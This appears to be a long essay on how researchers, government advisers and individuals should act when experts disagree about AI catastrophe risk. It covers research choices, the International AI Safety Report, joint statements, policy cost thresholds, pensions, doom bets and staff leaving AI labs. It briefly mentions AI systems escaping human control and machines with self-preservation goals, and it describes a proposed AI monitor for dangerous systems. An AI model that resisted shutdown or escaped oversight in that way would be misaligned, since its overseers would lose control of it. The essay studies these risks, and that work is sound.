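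Each assumption supports part of the plan. If AI abilities grow smoothly, researchers can test safety methods on current systems and expect to notice when those methods begin to fail. If powerful AI might arrive soon, they should favour methods that companies can quickly add to their existing training. A staff member who gives smooth growth only a 70% chance can still work to this plan, and she knows which parts to worry about if abilities jump suddenly.

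Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) instead described a range of scenarios, from easy to hard, and proposed research that would be useful in each. If safety turns out to be easy, existing methods will largely control AI, and the main dangers will come from how people use it. In intermediate scenarios, disaster is possible but a lot of good research could prevent it. In the hardest, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and researchers can help most by proving this and persuading the world to stop building it. Anthropic warned that a hard scenario might look like an easy one until AI systems became very powerful.

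This is Kitcher's division of labour inside one company, where people can work on a scenario without believing in it. But the company still needs credences to decide how many people to assign to each scenario, because that depends on how likely the scenario is and how much good the work would do.

### One credence for everything

The researcher might do the same with her own career. On the one-credence view, she has a single probability for the catastrophe picture and uses it for every decision, including what to work on. Suppose that research on controlling dangerous AI is worth 50 if the catastrophe picture is right and nothing otherwise. Research on the everyday harms of AI is worth 4 if the sceptical picture is right and nothing otherwise. If her credence in the catastrophe picture is p, she should choose the first agenda when:

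50p > 4(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 4/54, or about 7.4%. At the arithmetic compromise of 10.06%, the first agenda is worth 5.03 and the second 3.60, so she should keep working on control. She doesn't need to believe or endorse the catastrophe picture to reach this conclusion. At the geometric compromise of 1.7%, the first agenda is worth 0.85 and the second 3.93, so she should switch.

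It is awkward that her choice of career depends on which average she uses, and the values are disputable too. A sceptic might say that even if AI is dangerous, nobody can learn much today about controlling machines that don't yet exist, so the first agenda is worth 10 at most. The threshold then rises to 4/14, or about 29%, and she should switch even at her original 20%. To answer him, she would have to explain in detail how the danger will arise and how her research would help, and she would draw that explanation from her working conviction. So she still needs the conviction on the one-credence view.

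Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probability itself. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between 9% and 10%. But the researcher still has to choose a topic, and in choosing she treats one picture as more worth her time than the other.

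Endorsement is supposed to add persistence, advocacy and motivation. The calculation can explain much of the persistence. Suppose after ten years of specialised work, the researcher could contribute only a fifth as much to the sceptical agenda as a newcomer with the right training, so it is worth 0.8 to her instead of 4. The credence she needs to stay then falls to about 1.6%, so she should stay at a credence of 1.7% even without the bonus from Fleisher's rule.

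The researcher can also advocate with a single credence, by arguing for conditional claims about what would follow if the picture were right. Staying motivated is harder, because at 10% she thinks her life's work is probably about a danger that isn't there. Some people could live with that, but others would lose heart. *AI 2027* contains carefully developed details that its writers thought unlikely, but they were convinced of the general picture, so it doesn't show that people can work without conviction. If the researcher needs to feel convinced to work, she may let herself become absorbed in the picture while she works, but she should return to 10% when she decides whether to take on a project.

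### Research is an action too

The strongest objection to separating research from decisions is that choosing research is a decision, one that uses people and money and sometimes changes the world outside the laboratory. Larsen complains that far too few people are working on the intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor could just as fairly complain that too few study how attackers use AI. The 4 in the calculation covers what the researcher gives up by not working on the sceptical agenda herself, but not the assistants she hires or the grant that somebody else would have won.

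Research on AI safety may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers need access to the most capable models to make them safe, but acknowledged that building such models could accelerate the progress it was worried about. It gave this as a reason for generally not publishing work that would make AI more capable. Lifland's favourite neglected question is how well AI can judge which experiments are worth running. He would like people to measure this, but a good test could also help companies train AI to get better at it.

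Suppose there is an even chance that the researcher's results will help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and that this would subtract 120 from the agenda's value if the catastrophe picture is right. The expected loss is 60, which is more than the 50 her agenda was worth, so the agenda is now worth −10 if she is right about the danger and nothing if she is wrong. No probability that she is right can justify it, and its expected value falls as she becomes more convinced of the danger. A researcher who defends risky work by saying how frightened she is of AI may therefore be giving a reason against it.

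Other harms occur whichever camp is right. Larsen would like faster progress on lie detectors, which could help governments check that nobody is breaking an agreement on AI. He recognises that they have drawbacks and wants developers to work openly so that no single government can capture the technology. A government that did could use it on its own citizens even if AI never became dangerous. Suppose this possibility lowers the first agenda's value by 3 whichever camp is right. The researcher should then prefer that agenda only if 50p − 3 is more than 4(1 − p), which requires a credence above 13%. At 20%, it scores 7 against 3.2 and looks well worth pursuing. At 10.06%, it scores 2.03 against 3.60, and she should not pursue it.

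Here her conviction and the compromise estimate support different choices, and a mistake would harm many people who agree with the sceptics. If that is why the compromise estimate should guide advice to a minister, it should guide this choice too.

Researchers can safely choose a project on conviction when the worst result of being wrong is that they waste some of their own time. Ellie's research on moths is like this, and so is a good deal of theoretical work on AI. *AI 2027* is a mixed case. It aims at accurate prediction, and anyone can compare the story with events. But it was also meant to reach a wide audience, and Lifland thinks it has brought people into AI safety. If so, those people changed careers partly because of the story, and its effects have already spread beyond the field. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further, because the team presents its story, in which the American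 and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation. The estimate behind it should therefore take account of the sceptics' views.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between the camps will work for many policies, but they call it healthy in research funding. They want more money for the questions that matter on their own view and for collaborations between researchers from opposing camps. A funder who followed this advice would support both pictures in proportion to their promise, and the researchers on each project could then work wholeheartedly from one picture.

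So the researcher should use her action-guiding credence to decide whether to take on a project, how many people to hire for it and whether to publish methods that others could misuse. After that, she can reason from the catastrophe picture as much as she likes, asking what would happen if it were right and which experiment would show it is wrong.

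## Advising governments, 2023 to 2026

A researcher who has chosen her projects must still decide what to tell a minister. She could say that AI is too dangerous to leave alone, or she could give a probability and let the minister judge whether it is high enough to act on. Philosophers of science debated a similar choice in the 1950s.

### Vaccines for children and monkeys

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make moral judgements as part of their work. Their job is to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose inspectors test samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings, and find the batches equally likely to be sound. They could reasonably pass the bearings and reject the vaccine, because bad vaccine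 would do far more harm.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. The evidence that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus may be strong enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A single verdict can't suit both, and if the scientist applies the strictest standard to be safe, the vet gets the wrong answer. So the scientist should report a probability, and the doctor and the vet should each combine it with what they stand to lose.

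On this view, the researcher shouldn't tell the minister that AI is "too dangerous", because whether it is depends on which policy the minister is considering. It takes much less evidence of danger to justify making companies report accidents than to justify closing them down.

Jeffrey's view also explains how the same probability can justify research but not a law. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he isn't sure of everything he has said about knowledge, but insists that people will be better off if they inquire. Jeffrey reads this as a bet. If knowledge is valuable enough and inquiry takes little effort, inquiring is rational even if the chance of success is one in a thousand. This is the one-credence view, which doesn't require a separate attitude for research.

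Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should only report probabilities. He said a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept such hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. AI risk illustrates the difficulty, because the evidence about AI doesn't determine whether the researcher should report her own 20%, the arithmetic compromise of 10.06% or the geometric compromise of 1.7%.

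Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments. She generalises his assumption about how scientists have to report their results, and completes his reply by distinguishing private from public decisions. Suppose the minister's office wants the researcher to describe the risk as "remote", "possible" or "likely". If the researcher writes "remote", the minister may ignore a 10% chance of disaster. If she writes "possible", the minister may spend a fortune on something that the sceptics put at 0.12%. To choose a word, she has to judge which mistake would be worse. In her private decisions, she doesn't have to choose a word because she can use the number itself.

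*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, from the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, warns that such judgements will make scientific advice more political. It criticises the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks scientists should consider the social consequences when the evidence is uncertain. One of her examples is a form of air pollution with a cheap remedy. Politicians would probably pay for that anyway, and it is much less clear what an adviser should do when the remedy is expensive and would leave some people worse off. The warning is reasonable, but the researcher doesn't avoid the problem by keeping quiet about her judgement. She can at least tell the minister which mistake she was trying to avoid.

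### A report by people who disagree

In November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair a scientific report on AI safety for about 30 governments. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the project was modeled on the panel that reviews climate research for the world's governments. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it could wipe out humanity. Some of the report's readers and contributors would think that absurd. Kapoor helped to write the first two full editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser on both.

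*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the likelihood of extreme failures of control as "highly contentious". It added that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is scarce but can't replace research. Ninety-six experts wrote the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). They recommended no policies and said they still disagreed on questions large and small.

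They reported that experts disagreed about "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. Some considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. Other writers could repeat this summary without distorting it, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes nearly the same wording in full.

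*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reduced the three opinions to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. The second group could include both someone who gives it a 60% chance and someone who gives it 1%. A minister who read only this edition wouldn't learn that some experts expect loss of control to happen. But it explains more clearly what the experts disagree about: how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to use its abilities against people, and where people will deploy it, a choice governments can influence.

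Neither edition's chapter on loss of control gives a probability. Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities for a narrower question, whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. They report both figures without averaging them. For progress up to 2030, they describe four scenarios from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible but give no odds, so a minister could not tell how seriously to take the first, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have already ruled that scenario out.

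### What the chair thinks

Bengio's own statements have been much more alarming. In October 2025, he warned that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by building machines with self-preservation goals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial system, he extrapolated from a graph of AI's progress to human-level AI within five years. The 2026 edition includes that outcome as one of four scenarios, and the other three are slower.

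In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio had become more optimistic because of his own research. He wants to build an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own, which could then monitor more dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues, in the report he chaired, give an approach of this kind two sentences in their list of ways to prevent loss of control and don't rank it above the others. This is some evidence that a person can keep research convictions out of official advice, though he had lead writers, reviewers and sceptical colleagues to help him. An adviser working alone would have less help doing so.

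Bengio has also tried to show which role he is speaking in. Some of his slides label one point "Report conclusion" and the next "Personal conclusion". One report conclusion was that competition between developers leads them to neglect safety. His personal conclusion was that an arms race between countries could be even harder to deal with, because no world authority can enforce safety standards. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, published when the 2026 edition came out, the reporter noted when he was speaking as a researcher. Asked in that role whether anyone would learn to make AI safe in time, he said he really didn't know.

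The labels are sometimes lost. *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio prepared for a hearing in the California Assembly, lists the chairmanship among his titles directly under that heading. A legislator could easily have taken the heading for a finding of the report. But the contributors to the 2026 edition thought that AI systems weren't yet capable of causing a loss of control, although they took other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, more seriously. Few people who see a slide will look for the notice in both editions that separates their contents from the chair's views.

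### The two camps write together

In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop at CSET, the research centre that had criticised single probabilities of doom. They and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, tried to find something about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. Carlini drafted a statement of what the camps had in common, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

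They agreed on a fair number of policies:

- Governments and companies should fund research on making AI behave as intended, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, and should treat every AI system as possibly unsafe.
- AI systems of the present kind should not have independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should publish their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
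- Governments should employ people who understand AI, and watch for any company that is secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.
- It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.

The long-term dispute remained. The *AI 2027* team thought it more likely than not that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team also thought that once AI was much more capable than people, safety would depend entirely on giving it the right goals, because other safeguards would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expected those other safeguards to keep helping.

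Nobody had to average probabilities to produce the list, because each side could support its policies for different reasons. Both could support independent audits, for example, much as the doctor and the vet might both want the same vaccine tested. But the list doesn't include a pause in development or a limit on how capable AI may become. The method worked for policies that had few drawbacks on either view, and it made no progress on those with larger drawbacks.

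The two sides also jointly forecast that the world of early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with AI succeeding at more tasks but unable to discover new science independently. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that on 16 October an internal model had found the core of a new method for solving a famous logic problem, with no human input. The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in computer science had depended. OpenAI released its own refutation the same month, with a computer-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Both camps may have meant sciences that need experiments, but on an ordinary reading, their forecast about scientific discovery proved wrong in less than a year.

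The other half of that forecast, about jobs and daily life, may still mostly come true. The *AI 2027* team had agreed to the forecast "only barely", and mainly because they didn't expect AI that could do everything by then. Both sides seem to have assumed that AI would become able to make discoveries independently at the same time as it gained the rest of human ability. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they had read the same test results and talked to the same people, though a minister could be forgiven for trusting a forecast that such determined opponents had signed. Averaging their estimates wouldn't have corrected a mistake that both sides made.

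### When the camps' difference matters

A minister often doesn't need to know which camp is right. Suppose that a policy costs C, that a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that the policy would remove a fraction r of that loss. If the probability of a catastrophe without the policy is p, the expected benefit is p × r × L. The policy is worth adopting when the benefit is greater than the cost, which means when:

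p > C / (rL)

Let the loss be £100 trillion and let each policy remove 1% of it, for instance by preventing one catastrophe in a hundred. Then rL is £1 trillion, and a policy costing £1 billion is worth adopting if p is above 0.1%. The figures are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the price:

| Cost of policy | Threshold for p | Sceptic (0.12%) | Geometric compromise (1.7%) | Arithmetic compromise (10.06%) | Concerned researcher (20%) |
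|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| £10 billion | 1% | Refuse | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| £50 billion | 5% | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt | Adopt |
| £150 billion | 15% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt |

The two camps' estimates differ by a factor of 167, but they give the same advice on the cheapest policy. They would probably agree on most of the joint statement's policies too. Only the sceptic opposes the £10 billion policy, and only the concerned researcher supports the £150 billion one. Under either way of compromising, the £10 billion policy would be adopted and the £150 billion one rejected.

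For the £50 billion policy, the adviser's choice of average determines whether the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit is about £101 billion using the arithmetic mean, twice the cost, but only £17 billion using the geometric mean, about a third of the cost. A minister who hears only the result won't know that the adviser has in effect made the decision.

The size of L depends on value judgements. If the loss includes everyone who might ever have been born, L becomes so large that every threshold falls almost to zero, and even the sceptic has to adopt all four policies. That seems a good reason to be suspicious of enormous values of L, or at least to let elected politicians choose L.

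The camps may disagree even more about how much a restriction would reduce the risk (r) than about the probability of catastrophe (p). Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, r is negative, and no value of p could justify the restriction. The researcher may be right that the danger is 20% and still be recommending something that increases it. A minister therefore needs an adviser's estimate of r as well as p.

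### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think advisers should not give governments probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that a forecaster can offer only her own judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no theory to calculate from. People might trust that judgement if she had been right before.

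They argue that even an excellent forecasting record would not help here. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same except that she never went below 1%, the second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Being fairly sure of telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The two camps differ in just this range of low probabilities, so records of everyday forecasts can't settle which of them is right.

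They also argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who bans the free release of AI models has to explain the ban to those who would have used them, and citing the experts' median estimate of 3% would explain it poorly. Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

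Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of probability as a degree of belief. That is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities are too poorly grounded to justify a costly law.

One of the essay's readers replied more convincingly that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also have to do some good if the risk is high. Applied strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's test would rule out even the £1 billion policy in the table, which the sceptic's own figure supports, unless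 it had other benefits.

A minister who rejects the £10 billion policy is acting as if p were below 1%, even if they refuse to use a number. People whom a catastrophe would harm could reasonably reject that assumption too. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That argument is persuasive for bans but much less so for audits, which restrict very little.

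Another reader pointed out that a probability of doom may already include the effects of policy. If astronomers saw a large asteroid coming, the chance of an impact might be low only because everyone expected governments to try to divert it. The formula should use the probability of catastrophe if the government doesn't act. If a sceptic says 0.12% because she trusts governments to step in, she is estimating something else, and a minister who takes her figure as a reason not to act has misunderstood it.

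### Three ways to answer the minister

The simplest rule for an adviser is to give her own estimate. This is honest and easy to explain, and a minister who consults several people can combine their answers. Paul Christiano, later head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, had published personal estimates before he took the job, so anyone who appointed him could know roughly what he thought. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists them as a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time. But if the minister has only one adviser, the choice of adviser determines the policy under this rule. A concerned adviser would support everything in the table, and a sceptical one only the first row.

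If the adviser gives the compromise instead, her appointment matters less. However, she has to choose an average, and if several advisers do this, the minister may count some opinions twice. The compromise also hides whether the experts agree. "About 10%" could mean that all of them put the risk at 10%, or that half put it at 20% and half at almost nothing. Suppose, for the £50 billion policy, that each camp has an even chance of being right. Adopting the policy at once is worth £101 billion minus £50 billion, or about £51 billion. If the minister could first find out which camp was right, she would adopt the policy only if it was the concerned camp, and would then gain £200 billion minus £50 billion, or £150 billion. An even chance of that gain is worth £75 billion, so finding out is worth up to £24 billion if it causes no delay. If all the experts agreed on 10%, there would be no such disagreement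 for her to pay to resolve.

The third rule is to give both figures with labels. The researcher might say, "My own estimate is 20%. Equally well-informed people say 0.12%. I would use 10% for this decision, and a different way of averaging gives 1.7%." This takes about ten seconds longer than either of the other answers. The minister can still pick whichever number suits her, as she could by choosing her adviser, but the labels at least let other people see that she has done so.

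A good label also explains where the two figures part company. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invites readers to put in their own probabilities for four steps. The first is that sufficiently powerful AI arrives. The next two are that someone tells it to do something catastrophic, or gives it instructions that make it dangerous by accident. The last is that existing defences protect people anyway. He asks readers to assume that there is no relevant new regulation, which deals with the asteroid problem. Suppose both camps give the first step 90%. The concerned researcher puts the chance of dangerous instructions of either kind at 50% and the chance that defences fail at 45%, while the sceptic says 2.7% and 5%:

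concerned researcher: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 20%

sceptic: 0.9 × 0.027 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12%

The minister can now see that the two agree about powerful AI but disagree about what people will do with it and how well the defences will work, so she can put more specific questions to experts on each. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses a similar model, in which other philosophers start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it. In either model, the final number is only as good as the guesses behind it, but a minister can question four separate guesses more easily than a single overall guess.

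People who fear a catastrophe may object to this kind of advice because a minister who hears that experts disagree may well conclude that she can wait. In the smoke experiment, people who saw that others were calm stayed in their seats, and advisers who tone down their warnings out of respect for calmer colleagues could have the same effect on a government. The objection is fair against a bare statement that opinions vary, and against the 2026 edition's two groups, because the second group does not show the experts who expect the worst separately. It is much weaker against the labelled answer, which includes the 20% in full, and even the 10% in that answer supports three of the four policies in the table.

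An adviser who is very worried should still give the minister the probability she believes, even when being ignored would be much worse than causing unnecessary expense. Raising the number would repeat the mistake of the scientist who applies the child's standard to the monkey, and other officials might use it for decisions she never had in mind. It would also count the same harm twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. If she thinks the minister isn't taking the loss seriously enough, she should argue about the loss itself.

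## Savings, bets and careers, 2017 to 2026

A minister whose adviser warns that AI might wipe out humanity may wonder whether the adviser lives as though she believes it. The adviser probably has savings and a family, and may have a well-paid job at a company that builds AI. By Aird's rule, she should base her private decisions on her all-things-considered estimate. But outsiders can't easily tell which estimate a person has used, or whether she has used one at all.

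### Pensions and holidays

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no longer saves for retirement. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* repeats the explanation from The Atlantic that Soares doesn't expect the world to be around.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon have changed their plans because they expect an economic upheaval, not extinction. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Sharon Korinek says she has budgeted all her life but now wants to take the extra, very expensive holiday. The couple can afford it partly because they have stopped saving for one large future expense for their children, a decision that has caused many arguments. She used to do financial work for private companies and hasn't gone back to an office job because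 she doesn't see the point. Marketplace notes that the same forecast could lead another family to save as much as possible in case of mass unemployment.

Other people make smaller changes. One person in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still saves for retirement but spends more freely, throws more parties, gives only to projects that reduce existential risk and has moved into AI work. In another thread, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a commenter points out that American retirement accounts have advantages that don't depend on living to retire. For example, means tests generally ignore them, and creditors who win a lawsuit can't take the money in some of them. A pessimist may therefore pay into a pension just for these advantages.

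These anecdotes can't show how common such choices are, because a researcher who has stopped saving for retirement is more newsworthy than one who still pays into a pension.

### What 20% does to a pension

Suppose the researcher has an income of 100 and chooses how much of it, s, to save for retirement. She wants to maximise

ln(100 − s) + 0.5(1 − p) ln(s)

where p is the chance of a catastrophe before she retires. The logarithms mean that extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. The 0.5 means that she gives her retirement half as much weight as the present. The formula ignores interest and assumes that savings are worthless after a catastrophe.

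At the best s, the last unit she saves costs her as much today as she expects to gain from it later. So 1/(100 − s) = 0.5(1 − p)/s, which gives:

s = 100(1 − p)/(3 − p)

The forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* offers a simpler rule, which is to multiply normal savings by the chance of a normal future. The table compares the two rules.

| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Best savings | Savings by the forum's rule |
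|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1.7% (geometric compromise) | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| 10.1% (arithmetic compromise) | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| 20% | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The thread warns that people should probably save somewhat more than its rule suggests, and the formula agrees.

The researcher saves 28.6 if she uses her own estimate and 31.0 if she uses the arithmetic compromise. This small difference still overstates the effect, because her 20% covers the whole period to 2100 and she will retire long before then. She can therefore use either estimate to plan her pension without much harm.

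Someone at 95% has far more to lose by using the wrong estimate. If she averaged with the same sceptic, her estimate would fall to 47.6% and she would save 20.8, more than eight times as much. If she doesn't average and no catastrophe happens, she will retire on about 7% of what an unworried person would have saved.

Savings also reveal little about what a person believes, because in the formula they depend on p only through the product 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.4 for the researcher. A person who sees no danger from AI but gives retirement a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 also saves 28.6. If a state pension will pay the equivalent of 20 in any case, the best choice is to save nothing whenever p is above 60%, so a person with no savings could put p at 65% or 99%. She could also be an optimist who expects AI to make everybody rich.

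Fear of AI can also lead people to save more. The thread includes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon and for those whose employers match their contributions.

### A hundred dollars until 2030

Bets seem a more direct test, but the winner of an ordinary bet on doom couldn't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the detailed terms in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are "running around on the surface of the Earth". As Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the pessimist gets extra money to spend before the world ends, and the optimist gets the stake back with a profit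 if it doesn't.

Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, because $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Refusing Caplan's offer isn't evidence of secret optimism, because the offer makes financial sense only for someone who can't get money more cheaply. Suppose a pessimist can borrow $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation. She will owe about $129 in 2030 if the world survives, compared with $200 under Caplan's terms. If the world doesn't survive, she will owe nothing under either loan. She should therefore prefer the ordinary loan, whether she puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. Spending $100 of her own savings would also be better than taking Caplan's offer, if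 they earn 2%.

Yudkowsky had another motive for accepting. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and one on the American presidential election. Caplan had won every bet. Yudkowsky jokingly proposed using Caplan's record to keep the world in existence, and wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. Other readers doubted that either man would bother to settle the bet in 2030, or pointed out that the sum was trivial.

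A later bet was much larger. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the sceptic paid €10,000 in advance to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports, and hoped to end up with more money for animal welfare. Colbourn thought a small bet would attract no attention, and said he had offered to bet up to $250,000 to show he was serious. Losing such a bet is expensive, but if Colbourn was partly paying for publicity, the odds he accepted don't give his probability of catastrophe.

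Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky that doesn't depend on human extinction, so the winner could collect. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. One test is a fourfold rise in world output. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the speed of change, so this seems a better bet for them than one about extinction, though Karnofsky could win it even if AI is perfectly safe.

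The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* also describes spending and saving as weak signals, partly because many people are bad at saving anyway. It suggests looking at whether pessimists put their time and money into preventing the disaster. It finds that the prominent ones mostly do, but notes that those are the ones people see.

### Leaving, staying and joining

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, in a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Public attention to AI risk surged in the days that followed, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

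Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve superintelligence alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He also called the risk from current systems low, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, so he could keep working on today's models without believing they were about to kill anyone.

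That same week, Paul Christiano made the opposite choice from Coxon and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he joined to reduce the risks he was warning about.

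Coxon is not necessarily the most frightened of the three. As with risky research projects, the choice depends mostly on whether a person's work does more good than harm, and the probability of catastrophe hardly affects that. Suppose the researcher works at an AI company. Her safety research cuts the danger by one part in 10,000, but she also helps the company release models sooner, which raises it by two parts in 10,000. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, her staying adds 0.002 percentage points to the risk. If it is 10.06%, her staying adds about 0.001 points. If only the risk matters, she should leave on either estimate, though she should stay on both if the sizes of the two effects were swapped.

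Her credence affects how much money she should be willing to give up, but the stakes are so large that even this effect may not matter. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. A cut of 0.001 points would therefore save about 80,000, which far outweighs anyone's salary. Benefits this large can justify almost any sacrifice and almost any job, so she mainly needs to judge correctly whether her work would lower the risk or raise it.

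Coxon and Hubinger could therefore have the same credences and both be choosing well, because Coxon's work made models more capable, whereas Hubinger's job is to find out what is wrong with them. A safety researcher has a better case for staying than an equally worried pretraining researcher.

People who stay at AI companies often say that someone less careful would replace them if they left. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, describes former colleagues as trapped between this thought and the fear of taking part in enormous harm. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he is joining METR because outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier, and he thinks independent checks would change the companies' incentives. In a TIME interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful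 AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon described a more passive attitude among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on trying to make their own work safe.

Each person may be right that someone else would take their place if they left. But every employee can say this about the next applicant, and every company can say it about its rivals, so the argument can keep a whole industry in a race that most of its members fear.

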